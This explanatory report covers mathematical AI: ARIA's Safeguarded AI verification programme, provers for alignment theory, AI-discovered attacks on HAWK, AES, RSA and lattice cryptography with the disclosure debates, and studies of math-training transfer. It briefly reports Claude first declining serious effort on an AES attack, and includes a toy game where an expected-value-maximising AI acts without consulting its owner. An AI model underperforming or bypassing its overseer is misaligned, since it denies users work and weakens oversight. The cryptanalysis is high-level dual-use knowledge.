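The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, set out to try this scheme on real systems. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple predicted that people would eventually build models that humans could audit, covering the physical and social conditions for human flourishing. The document concedes that formally verifying a fully general AI may be impossible. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the resulting programme has £59 million. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple's direction and is due to end in late 2027.

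ARIA has since changed most of the plan. The table draws on ARIA's programme pages, its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* and the revised plan that Ammann set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026.

| Part | Original plan | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs | A shared language and platform | ARIA widened the scope and added £18 million |
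| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit, from early 2026 to the end of 2027 | ARIA cancelled it |
| Applications | AI with safety guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials | ARIA dropped the second phase for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity |

Dalrymple explains the first of these decisions in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General models had improved so quickly that many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop would probably soon exist without that funding. ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

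Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds a political reason. The programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should only be deployed behind a "gatekeeper", a check like the one in the vaccine store. She now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely. ARIA also says that rapid progress in AI has disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

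The new work resembles ordinary software verification. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now use the internet to send data that once travelled on dedicated wires. In September 2026, ARIA opened a call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack the software they build. Ammann still hopes to move on to physical systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

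ARIA dropped the phase that would have tested safety proofs most directly on AI in charge of physical systems, so that part of the scheme remains largely untested. ARIA doesn't say that it changed course because the proofs had failed. The first phase showed that a world model can take a lot of preparation. To model drug supply chains, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in them.

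### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that the scheme can work for the systems that matter most. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* singles out two critiques as the most substantive: a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* by Andrew Dickson.

**The world model.** Physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of rules from which a prover could derive the effects of an action. Even with such rules, people would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Hatfield-Dodds says one group of proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

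In the examples Dalrymple and colleagues give, the demands on the world model grow quickly. For translating a program from C to Rust, the model only has to cover the program's permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, but for an AI that diagnoses diseases, it has to cover the human body.

They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a plan needs only one route that works and can avoid whatever the planner can't predict, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route to harm. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't inspect.

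AI might learn a suitable world model from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a predictive model as they act and build a simpler, symbolic version of it for formal verification. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error introduced by such a simplification. Measuring this error would help estimate ε, but the proposal is still a research agenda.

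**The definition of harm.** Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that an AI may exploit the difference between harm and a measurable substitute for it. They discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, where whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but nobody can reliably read a neural network's beliefs.

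They reply that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of harm, and that many useful specifications don't need one. For example, a DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it can't make certain known pathogens. This avoids much of Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because checking an order against a list doesn't require a model of the human body. But it also gives less protection, because a new pathogen may not be on the list.

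**Human behaviour.** A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could specify that an AI will not exploit human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list a range of possible behaviours for each person, without predicting which will occur, and the verifier could check them all. The vaccine store example treats w this way. But if w could take any value, no action would pass the check. Similarly, if people might do almost anything after reading a persuasive message, the verifier would have to block nearly every message. The method therefore suits an AI that runs a cooling system better than one that talks to people.

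**Large networks.** A proof about every possible output of a large neural network is far beyond current methods. The vaccine store avoids this by checking each action separately. Ammann proposes another solution for cases such as a network that controls a power grid, where a direct proof may be out of reach. AI would search for a certificate, a mathematical function whose existence implies that the system is safe. For the store, the function could be the distance from 5 °C:

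```
V(T) = |T − 5|

The store is safe if                  V(T) ≤ 3
The verifier accepts u if             V(T + u) ≤ 2
w changes V by at most 1, so          V(next T) ≤ 3
```

Nobody could write such a function by hand for a power grid, but a second neural network could learn one. The verifier would then only have to check that the certificate's conditions hold in every state the world model allows, which Ammann expects to be much easier than finding the certificate.

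Critics also accuse supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can itself allow a small probability of harm. Another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor is meant to detect errors in that model.

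The objections are much weaker for software, because a program is already a formal object. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety and couldn't compete with generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of verification to fall once developers can reuse specifications and verification tools. That would make verification more competitive, but only for systems that people can specify.

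### Provers for alignment theory

Alignment researchers also look for general theorems about how AI systems will behave. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a game in which an AI and a human share a goal that only the human knows. In a simplified version, the AI has a plan whose value to its owner, U, is uncertain. It can act, switch itself off or ask the owner, who knows U and approves the plan only if U is positive. The expected values are:

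```
act          E[U]
switch off   0
ask          E[ max(U, 0) ]
```

Asking is never worse than the other two options, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Suppose U is 10 with 90% probability and −20 with 10% probability. Acting is then worth 7 on average, and asking is worth 9.

If the owner instead doesn't understand the plan and decides by tossing a coin, asking is worth only 3.5, so an AI that maximises expected value acts without asking. A prover could immediately prove the result for both versions, but it can't show which one is closer to how real owners behave.

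A forum post from December 2024, *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, predicted that models able to write near-superhuman proofs in Lean would arrive within months. It expected long-term planning to lag behind for a while, much as in Hilton's forecast, and researchers to be limited mainly by their ability to ask good questions. The post advised each researcher to prepare 100 to 1,000 questions. It also insisted on formal proofs, because models often hide the flaws in arguments they can't complete.

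AI reached roughly this level in 2026, later than predicted. Planning may no longer lag far behind, since the same models can now work for days in large groups.

The post's author, an undergraduate, spent a few weeks learning Lean and found that most of the concepts needed for the list of questions had no formal definitions there. These included computational complexity and Nash equilibria, situations in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The author began a project to add the missing definitions, but it soon became too large for one person.

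AI can now help write whole libraries, such as AI4SLT for the theory of machine learning, so missing definitions of established concepts are a smaller obstacle than before. ARIA also funds alignment theory, including Vanessa Kosoy's project "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". But there seems to be no prominent case yet of a prover settling an important question in the field.

There is still an argument for building provers specifically for this research. Developers can make AI more capable by trying many things and keeping what works, and theorems have contributed little to this so far. A safety measure for a very powerful system may have to work the first time, so theory is more valuable for safety than for capability.

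This argument depends on a safety-conscious project keeping its training methods secret and using its provers for nothing else, because the same methods might improve general models. Such a project may need more computing power than anyone outside a large AI company can afford, and inside such a company its methods would probably spread. ARIA instead plans to release its tools openly, and Dalrymple hopes AI companies will use them to train models in formal reasoning.

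### Turning concepts into mathematics

The main objection to this hope is that alignment research is held back by a lack of precise mathematical questions, not by the difficulty of proving theorems. In most of science and philosophy, turning a problem into such a question is most of the work, and nobody knows how to do it systematically. Few people can name a well-defined mathematical problem whose solution would make advanced AI much safer.

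Faster proofs can help with this too, because researchers often test a definition by working out what follows from it. In the example of the uncertain AI, a researcher using a prover would quickly find that the reassuring result depends on the owner's judgement, and could then try a better description of the owner. This should help most with ideas already close to mathematics, such as dividing a neural network into parts with separate functions. It helps much less with questions such as whether an AI's values would stay good as it learned, because nobody has an adequate definition to test.

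An AI that was good at finding definitions could remove this obstacle, but *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warns that it might also speed up AI development. AI's poor conceptual reasoning and its unreliability on tasks without a clear right answer may be holding back both safety research and AI development. In the discussion of *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI*, one participant expects AI to speed up capabilities research first, because success there is easier to measure. A checked proof measures success in alignment theory just as clearly, but only after someone has found the right definitions. Provers may therefore be one of the safer kinds of AI to improve for alignment research, but people would still have to find the definitions, which is the hardest step.

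## Code-breaking and other harmful uses

Alignment researchers still have few precise questions to give a prover, but cryptographers have had some for decades. Much of today's encryption is safe only because nobody knows how to solve certain mathematical problems quickly. Someone who found a fast method could read private messages or forge signatures without knowing anything about hacking. This makes cryptography the most direct case of dual use, where the same knowledge or tools serve both protective and harmful ends.

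### Why better mathematics threatens encryption

Two people who share a secret key can use a symmetric cipher such as AES, which scrambles data in several rounds. If they don't share a key, they first need public-key cryptography to set one up. One of them publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a private key that decrypts it. In RSA, a widely used system, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who knows the primes can work out the private key. A computer can multiply the primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from a 617-digit product, as used in RSA-2048. Digital signatures also use a key pair. Only the owner of the private key can sign, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

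Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI could make more progress against public-key cryptography than against symmetric ciphers. He explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that public-key systems need mathematical problems with a very convenient structure. People have found only a few such problems, and too few researchers have studied them to rule out better attacks. Symmetric ciphers don't need this structure, so their designers can make them as messy as they like.

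Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving a certain problem, but they can't prove that the problem is hard. Such a proof would settle another Millennium problem, P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. People believe these problems are hard because capable mathematicians have looked for fast ways to solve them and found none. That failure is weaker evidence once AI systems much better at mathematics are available.

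### Strength in bits

A system has n bits of strength if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. At a billion operations per second, 2³⁸ operations take under five minutes, 2⁶⁴ take about 585 years, and 2¹¹² take about 10¹⁷ years. Using a million computers instead of one offsets only about 20 bits of strength.

A key's strength in bits is usually lower than its length. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, RSA has 80 bits of strength with a 1,024-bit key and 112 with a 2,048-bit key, because the best factoring methods are far better than guessing. These numbers are based on the best known attack, so a single discovery can suddenly lower them.

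### HAWK and a weakened AES

Large quantum computers, if built, could break RSA. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore runs competitions to find replacements. One candidate, the signature scheme HAWK, had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

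The attack relies on a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. Earlier researchers had shown that such a symmetry would help an attacker who could find it efficiently. One of Claude's agents dismissed this idea, but a second made it work. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this area, and mostly gave organisational advice. Green points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools.

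The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates for the three versions of HAWK:

| Version | Operations before | Operations after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small test version | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | about 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | about 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 10³² times |

Anthropic describes this as halving HAWK's key strength, although the estimates in bits fall by only 28% to 41%. The attack on the test version runs in a few hours, so others can check that it works. The two larger versions are still impractical to attack. HAWK's designers could have restored the lost strength with larger keys, but that would have reduced its efficiency, which was its main attraction. They withdrew it from NIST's process on July 29, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Anthropic had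 told them about the attack in June, so they had at least four weeks to consider the decision.

Claude's other result was an attack on AES-128 reduced to seven of its ten rounds. Claude at first replied that nobody could improve on existing attacks, and worked on the problem seriously only after a few messages of encouragement. It then found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack is still impossible in practice, because the attacker would need 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted under the secret key. Claude took a week to find the attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green considers it a small advance.

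Anthropic also reported a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best earlier attack needed far more computation than any computer could do. The full versions of AES and LEA are unaffected.

### Faster attacks on short RSA keys

In September 2026, people using AI coding agents set two records for factoring RSA challenge numbers, first with an 862-bit number and then with an 896-bit one. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, points out that the AI had rewritten an existing method to run on many graphics chips, which took no new mathematics. Factoring the second number took about ten days on up to 2,048 chips. By the standard formula for that method, a 2,048-bit number needs roughly 35 billion times as much work, so the same chips would take about a billion years.

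The next results did involve new mathematics. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026), published on November 9, reported two improvements that DeepMind's agents had found with the help of cryptographers. One concerns forged signatures, which many systems try to prevent by adding fixed padding to the data before signing. iXBT's *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* reports that the agents proved that forging a signature is no harder with this padding than without it if the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more.

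Researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria, the two institutions that worked with DeepMind, had already weakened RSA without padding. Tom's Hardware reports that their attack reduces the strength of a 1,024-bit key from 80 bits to 65, and of a 2,048-bit key from 112 to 90. But the attacker first has to get the device that holds the key to answer billions of requests, which the operators of a well-run service would notice. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) puts DeepMind's attack at four billion requests for one forged signature.

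The size of the improvement is unclear. iXBT reports that the new method is 1,600 times better than the best known attack, but also that a test run took 3.5 times less processor time, and it doesn't explain how the two figures relate.

DeepMind's other result lets an attacker factor many keys of the same length with less computation, by reusing part of the calculation. Each further 1,024-bit key now takes about a thirtieth of the computation that earlier techniques needed. Security experts have long advised against keys this short, so the results mainly threaten old devices. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

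On November 25, Google published a claimed proof by another of its systems, Cogentic, that improves a 1992 guarantee on how quickly factoring time grows. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), the running time of the best practical method already seems to grow at the new rate, though nobody had proved it. The theorem would therefore be important to mathematicians but of no direct use to an attacker.

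### The lattice papers

Cryptographers want to replace RSA before large quantum computers arrive. NIST's main replacements are ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA, which signs data. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding a grid point very close to a given position is easy in two dimensions but seems extremely hard in hundreds, even for a quantum computer.

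Describing a general lattice in 256 dimensions takes a table of 256 × 256 numbers, or 65,536 in all. In a structured lattice, one row of 256 numbers can determine the rest. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices to keep keys small and calculations fast, but an attacker might be able to exploit the pattern. The official security analysis of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, stated that the best known attacks did not use this structure (quoted in the cr.yp.to blog, June 2026).

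On November 30, Anthropic published four papers based on work by an unreleased version of Claude. One presents a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure of structured lattices and is faster than earlier methods on extremely large ones. At the sizes people use, it is far slower than attacks that were already impractical. Anthropic tried and failed to turn it into a practical threat, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The company still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key systems, but it has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before. The other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices.

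The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) assessed the papers on the same day. It has 21 members, including Green and Dan Boneh of Stanford, who take part in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose and respond to broken cryptography. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, summarises their findings:

- Conventional computers gain no new way to attack the lattice systems in wide use.
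- Quantum computers gain nothing against unstructured lattices.
- The new attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security level of the two standards.

For comparison, AES-128 has only 2¹²⁸ possible keys. The group calls the attack "galactic", computer scientists' term for a method that is faster in theory but never in practice.

CIRG is more concerned about what happens as keys get longer. The paper's title describes its algorithms as "quasi-polynomial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Germany Investigates Whether RSA-2048 Has Been Cracked* (2026). Under an exponential attack, doubling the size n of a lattice roughly doubles its strength in bits. A typical quasi-polynomial attack takes n^(log₂ n) operations, which gives a strength of (log₂ n)² bits. Doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 then raises the strength only from 100 bits to 121. These figures are an illustration,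 since the real attack takes vastly more operations at such sizes. But if somebody greatly reduced that number, longer keys might be a poor remedy. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon and doesn't know whether they could ever endanger the standards.

The proofs still need human review. Anthropic released Lean versions, but only AI models have compared the formal theorems with those in the papers, so a specification gap is possible. CIRG calls its own statement an initial assessment.

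### The rumour about RSA

No AI company has claimed to have broken RSA-2048. In late November, people on social media said that one had broken it, but they were reacting to the lattice papers.

On November 26, Nature reported speculation that AI companies had found fast methods for the problems behind public-key cryptography. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough in code-breaking was coming, but that it would not put existing systems in immediate danger. On November 29, Anthropic's Steve Weis posted a link to CIRG's new website, and Elon Musk wrote that he had heard the RSA claim "from a few people". Germany's cybersecurity agency began to examine the matter. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained the main lattice paper, then said that it had nothing to do with RSA.

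Even a genuine breakthrough in factoring might not have broken RSA in practice. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* describes a hypothetical method that takes n¹⁰ operations for a key of n bits. Mathematicians would call that efficient because the number of operations is a fixed power of n, but a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 41 million years to break RSA-2048.

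Some leading mathematicians are nevertheless worried. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, considers all public-key cryptography at risk and estimates that breaking it is no harder than proving the Riemann Hypothesis, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*, which relays an article in The Times. A weakness of this comparison is that most mathematicians already believed the Riemann Hypothesis, so they expected a proof to exist, while a fast way to factor numbers on an ordinary computer may not exist.

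### Hybrid systems and replaceable algorithms

CIRG recommends that organisations continue to replace RSA and similar systems, because a quantum computer could break those with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs. It also recommends hybrids, which combine two systems so that an attacker has to break both. Two computers can agree on one secret with an older method and another with ML-KEM, then mix the two:

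```
K = H(K₁, K₂)

K₁   secret from an older method, such as elliptic curves
K₂   secret from ML-KEM
H    a function that scrambles its inputs and is hard to reverse
```

Someone who discovers only K₁ or only K₂ can't calculate K. Martin reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, usually combined with an older method. The combination protects users if a mathematician breaks ML-KEM tomorrow, but it would not protect them from someone with both a large quantum computer and a practical version of the lattice attack, because a quantum computer also breaks the older method. CIRG therefore wants NIST to standardise systems based on more varied mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

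Hybrids require extra computing and data, and give developers more code to maintain. Some uses of lattices also have no ready substitute. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, told researchers to look for other foundations for systems that calculate with encrypted data, "at least as a backup", according to The Block.

Engineers can also design software so that they can replace one algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. They have usually been slow to replace weak algorithms. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a function used in website certificates, was weak. When others broke it in 2017, one website in five still relied on it, according to SandboxAQ's *A Close Call*. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US government agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems set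 up keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' signatures, and until 2035 for the rest.

Replacing a broken encryption algorithm protects only future messages. Anyone who has recorded traffic encrypted with the old algorithm can read it once the algorithm is broken, and no software update can prevent that. This makes a mathematical break worse than most software flaws.

### Attackers and defenders in software

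Attackers rarely need to break the mathematics, because the programs that use it contain mistakes. Steve Omohundro, who proposed proof-carrying code as a safeguard together with Max Tegmark, has considered which side gains more from AI that can prove theorems. In his argument, a defender with a prover can rule out a whole set of attacks at once, but has to search for a suitable design as well. In symbols, where P is a program, a is an attack and A is a set of attacks:

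```
attacker:   given P, find one a that breaks P
defender:   find a useful P, and prove that no a in A breaks P
```

The defender has two advantages, although the attacker's task looks easier because one success is enough and P is already available to study. First, the defender's success lasts. Once a proof rules out every input that could overflow a program's memory, for example, attackers cannot find one however long they search. They have to look outside A, perhaps for a timing leak that the specification omits. Second, the defender chooses P and can pick a simpler design if the first one is too hard to verify.

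This advantage doesn't extend to the mathematics of encryption. A defender can prove that a program correctly implements RSA, but can't prove that no fast factoring method exists. Omohundro's argument is therefore much stronger for software flaws than for attacks like the one on HAWK.

The 2026 data can test the argument only indirectly, because most defenders still find and repair flaws one by one rather than prove that there are none. AI has clearly made finding flaws faster, and in two cases defenders found them first. Birch reports that the start-up AISLE found all twelve of the flaws that the encryption library OpenSSL fixed in its January release, some of them in code from 1998. In October, an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin's main software, and developers released a fix before they made the bug public.

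Repairs are the weak point in using AI to make software safer. Anthropic says that AI finds so many bugs that people struggle to confirm and fix them all. If AI finds 100 flaws a month in a product and its developers fix 60, the backlog grows by 40 a month, and an attacker with similar AI can find some of the unfixed flaws. Attackers can also discover a flaw by comparing the versions from before and after its repair, then target users who haven't updated.

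The figures METR collected are mildly encouraging because known exploitation of flaws rose far more slowly than the number of disclosed flaws, though some attacks go unnoticed. Verified software would prevent much of the backlog of flaws. Until more companies use it, the outcome depends on whether they can fix flaws as fast as AI finds them.

Formal proofs can also help attackers directly. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) proves in Lean that a certain quantum program would factor suitable RSA-2048 keys with a probability of at least 99%, and sets limits on the time and memory needed. An attacker with a large quantum computer would find that assurance useful, but nobody has one yet. Defenders can use the same limits to judge how soon they must stop using RSA.

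### Weapons physics and simulation

Mathematical AI could in principle help someone design a weapon, for instance by improving a simulation of a nuclear explosion. However, there seems to be no documented case of an AI's mathematical ability helping anyone build such a weapon, and no public experiment that measures how much it would help.

There are also reasons to expect a limited effect. A weapons simulation depends on measurements of real materials, which a theorem can't supply. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design within about three years. Even then, the calculations were a smaller obstacle than obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium. Chemical and biological weapons depend still more on laboratory work.

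The risk is probably greatest where a state already has the material and expertise but can't carry out tests. It would have to rely on simulation, and AI that improved the simulation code could save its experts time. Improving the code would take programming skill and physical judgement as well as proofs, so a general model is more likely to help than one that only proves theorems. A government would keep such work secret, so the lack of public cases is only weak reassurance.

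### Who learns of a break first

Software researchers customarily report flaws to the developers in private, give them time to release a fix, and then publish. This custom suited HAWK because it had identifiable designers and nobody depended on it. A break in RSA or ML-KEM would be much harder to handle. Replacement would take years, and thousands of organisations would have to act, so telling them all in confidence would be almost the same as publishing.

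Anthropic shared its lattice results privately with several cryptographers on November 16, two weeks before publication, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Some CIRG members also saw them early. The Free Press Journal reports that the US government received drafts too. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* praises disclosure to independent experts as better than secret disclosure to intelligence agencies, which may want to use a break themselves. Anthropic's approach only partly avoids that problem, because a government that receives an early draft could exploit a practical attack before anyone else can respond.

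The company decided for itself whom to tell and when. In July it had written that academia, government and industry needed to work out what researchers should do if AI broke a system in use, but this was still unsettled in December. Hours before the lattice papers came out, two members of the US Congress requested a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies. Bill Wright of the technology company Everpure told MeriTalk that the government needs a formal process to evaluate, disclose and respond to weaknesses that AI finds.

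Partial secrecy also caused problems. Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure the public. He had added to the speculation himself by posting a digital fingerprint of the paper's title to prove that he had the paper. Within an hour, somebody published the matching title. A short early statement naming the systems that were not at risk would probably have prevented most of the alarm without revealing the method.

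Someone who breaks a widely used cryptographic system may prefer to keep it secret. Birch recalls that in 1917 Britain read a secret German telegram and disguised how it had obtained the text, so that Germany would keep using the same codes. Kevin Buzzard suspects that AI companies are hiding cryptography results or selling them to governments, because their many recent mathematical results included none. He has offered no direct evidence, and the companies may equally have tried and failed, or avoided the subject because of the danger.

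If one group secretly breaks a cryptographic scheme, others might soon find the same break. Coinlive reports a start-up founder's claim that two students with AI agents reproduced about 80% of an unpublished Google result on quantum attacks over a weekend. This is weak evidence because the founder has a vested interest in the story. But the HAWK attack, which used known tools and cost about $100,000, also suggests that several groups with similar models could find the same weakness independently.

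Chris Peikert, a CIRG member at the University of Michigan, wants AI companies to publish their failed attacks as well as their successful ones, and to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models. If a company reported that its best model had spent a million dollars' worth of computing on ML-KEM without progress, cryptographers would have some evidence that the system is strong. They now hear mostly about successes, and organisations may abandon sound systems because of a rumour.

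## Whether training on mathematics produces general ability

If training on mathematics makes a model better at everything, a company that builds a mathematical AI first to postpone the risks of general AI will end up building a general AI, with all those risks. If the model improves only at mathematics, people could use it while other AI is still weak.

Developing AI for mathematics could lead to general AI in three ways. A model trained on mathematics might improve at other work, which researchers call transfer. Training methods and money from mathematical projects might go into other AI projects. New theorems or algorithms might make AI cheaper to train or more capable. A developer who prevents one of these may still allow another. For example, they might keep a prover narrow but publish a training method that improves somebody else's general model.

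### A model trained only on mathematics problems

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known controlled experiment on transfer, reported in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open 14-billion-parameter model already trained on a broad range of text, and trained copies of it on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Others learned by imitation, reproducing a larger model's worked solutions. The table gives scores in percent, and for imitation it shows the copy that was better at mathematics.

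| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
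| HaluEval (recognising invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two copies ended up almost equally good at competition mathematics. The one trained by reinforcement improved on all eight tests outside mathematics, while the one trained by imitation got much worse at following instructions and recognising invented facts. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published models. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not improved in other areas, and those trained by reinforcement did better than those trained by imitation.

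Imitation seems to do more damage than reinforcement learning because it changes more of the model's behaviour. When the team asked for a resignation email, the original model would have ranked 14 tokens differently in the reply from a copy trained by reinforcement learning, and 158 in the reply from one trained by imitation. The 158 included "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long calculation.

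To measure transfer, the team compared relative gains:

```
gain on a group of tests  =  average of (after − before) / before
index                     =  100 · (gain outside mathematics) / (gain in mathematics)
```

The reinforcement copy has an index of 79.6 on the reasoning tests outside mathematics (science, programming, planning and medicine). Most of that comes from the planning test, where a low starting score makes the relative gain very large. Without that test the index is only about 15, so 79.6 overstates how widely the mathematical gain carried over.

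The original model may have done so badly at planning partly because it didn't give its answers in the expected form. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that scored 13% on a standard mathematics test largely for that reason. The gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming are harder to explain this way, so some of the transfer is probably real.

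### Transfer into mathematics and out of it

Later experiments found less transfer from mathematics to other subjects. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from a single subject. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
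| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any of the four subjects raised mathematics scores by 18 points or more, but training on mathematics did little for the other subjects. Even the 9-point gain in science is doubtful, because it brought the model to only 19.6% on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25%. The model may mainly have learned to give a usable answer.

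Yang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had read so much mathematics before the experiment that practising almost any kind of reasoning brings out what it learned. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They used only puzzles in the later training of a seven-billion-parameter model, and the share of hard mathematics problems it could solve rose from 16% to 36%.

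If skills transfer more easily into mathematics than out of it, general training will also build mathematical skill, but training on mathematics alone won't produce a general model. This would help explain why general models lead in mathematics.

Training on mathematics can also weaken other skills. A copy trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test, but its score fell to 25.4% after further training on mathematics. A copy trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8%.

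The broad gains that Huan and colleagues found also seem to depend partly on the model they chose. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B on problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's training improved its programming, but not its performance on every task.

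Other work also suggests that training on mathematics has modest effects on other skills. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models kept or slightly improved their general logic and programming skills after reinforcement learning on mathematics. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning preserves other skills better than imitation does, but produces limited gains outside mathematics.

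### Why the same training helps one task and harms another

Cheng and colleagues attribute these mixed results to a change in which strategies the model chooses. They compared the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after mathematical training, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

Their theory treats an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Under simplifying assumptions, the probability that the trained model picks a strategy that works on a new task is:

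```
π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)
```

M is the set of strategies that work on the new task. S is the set that training favours for that task, and S ∩ M contains the strategies in both. π₀ is the total probability the model gave to a set of strategies before training.

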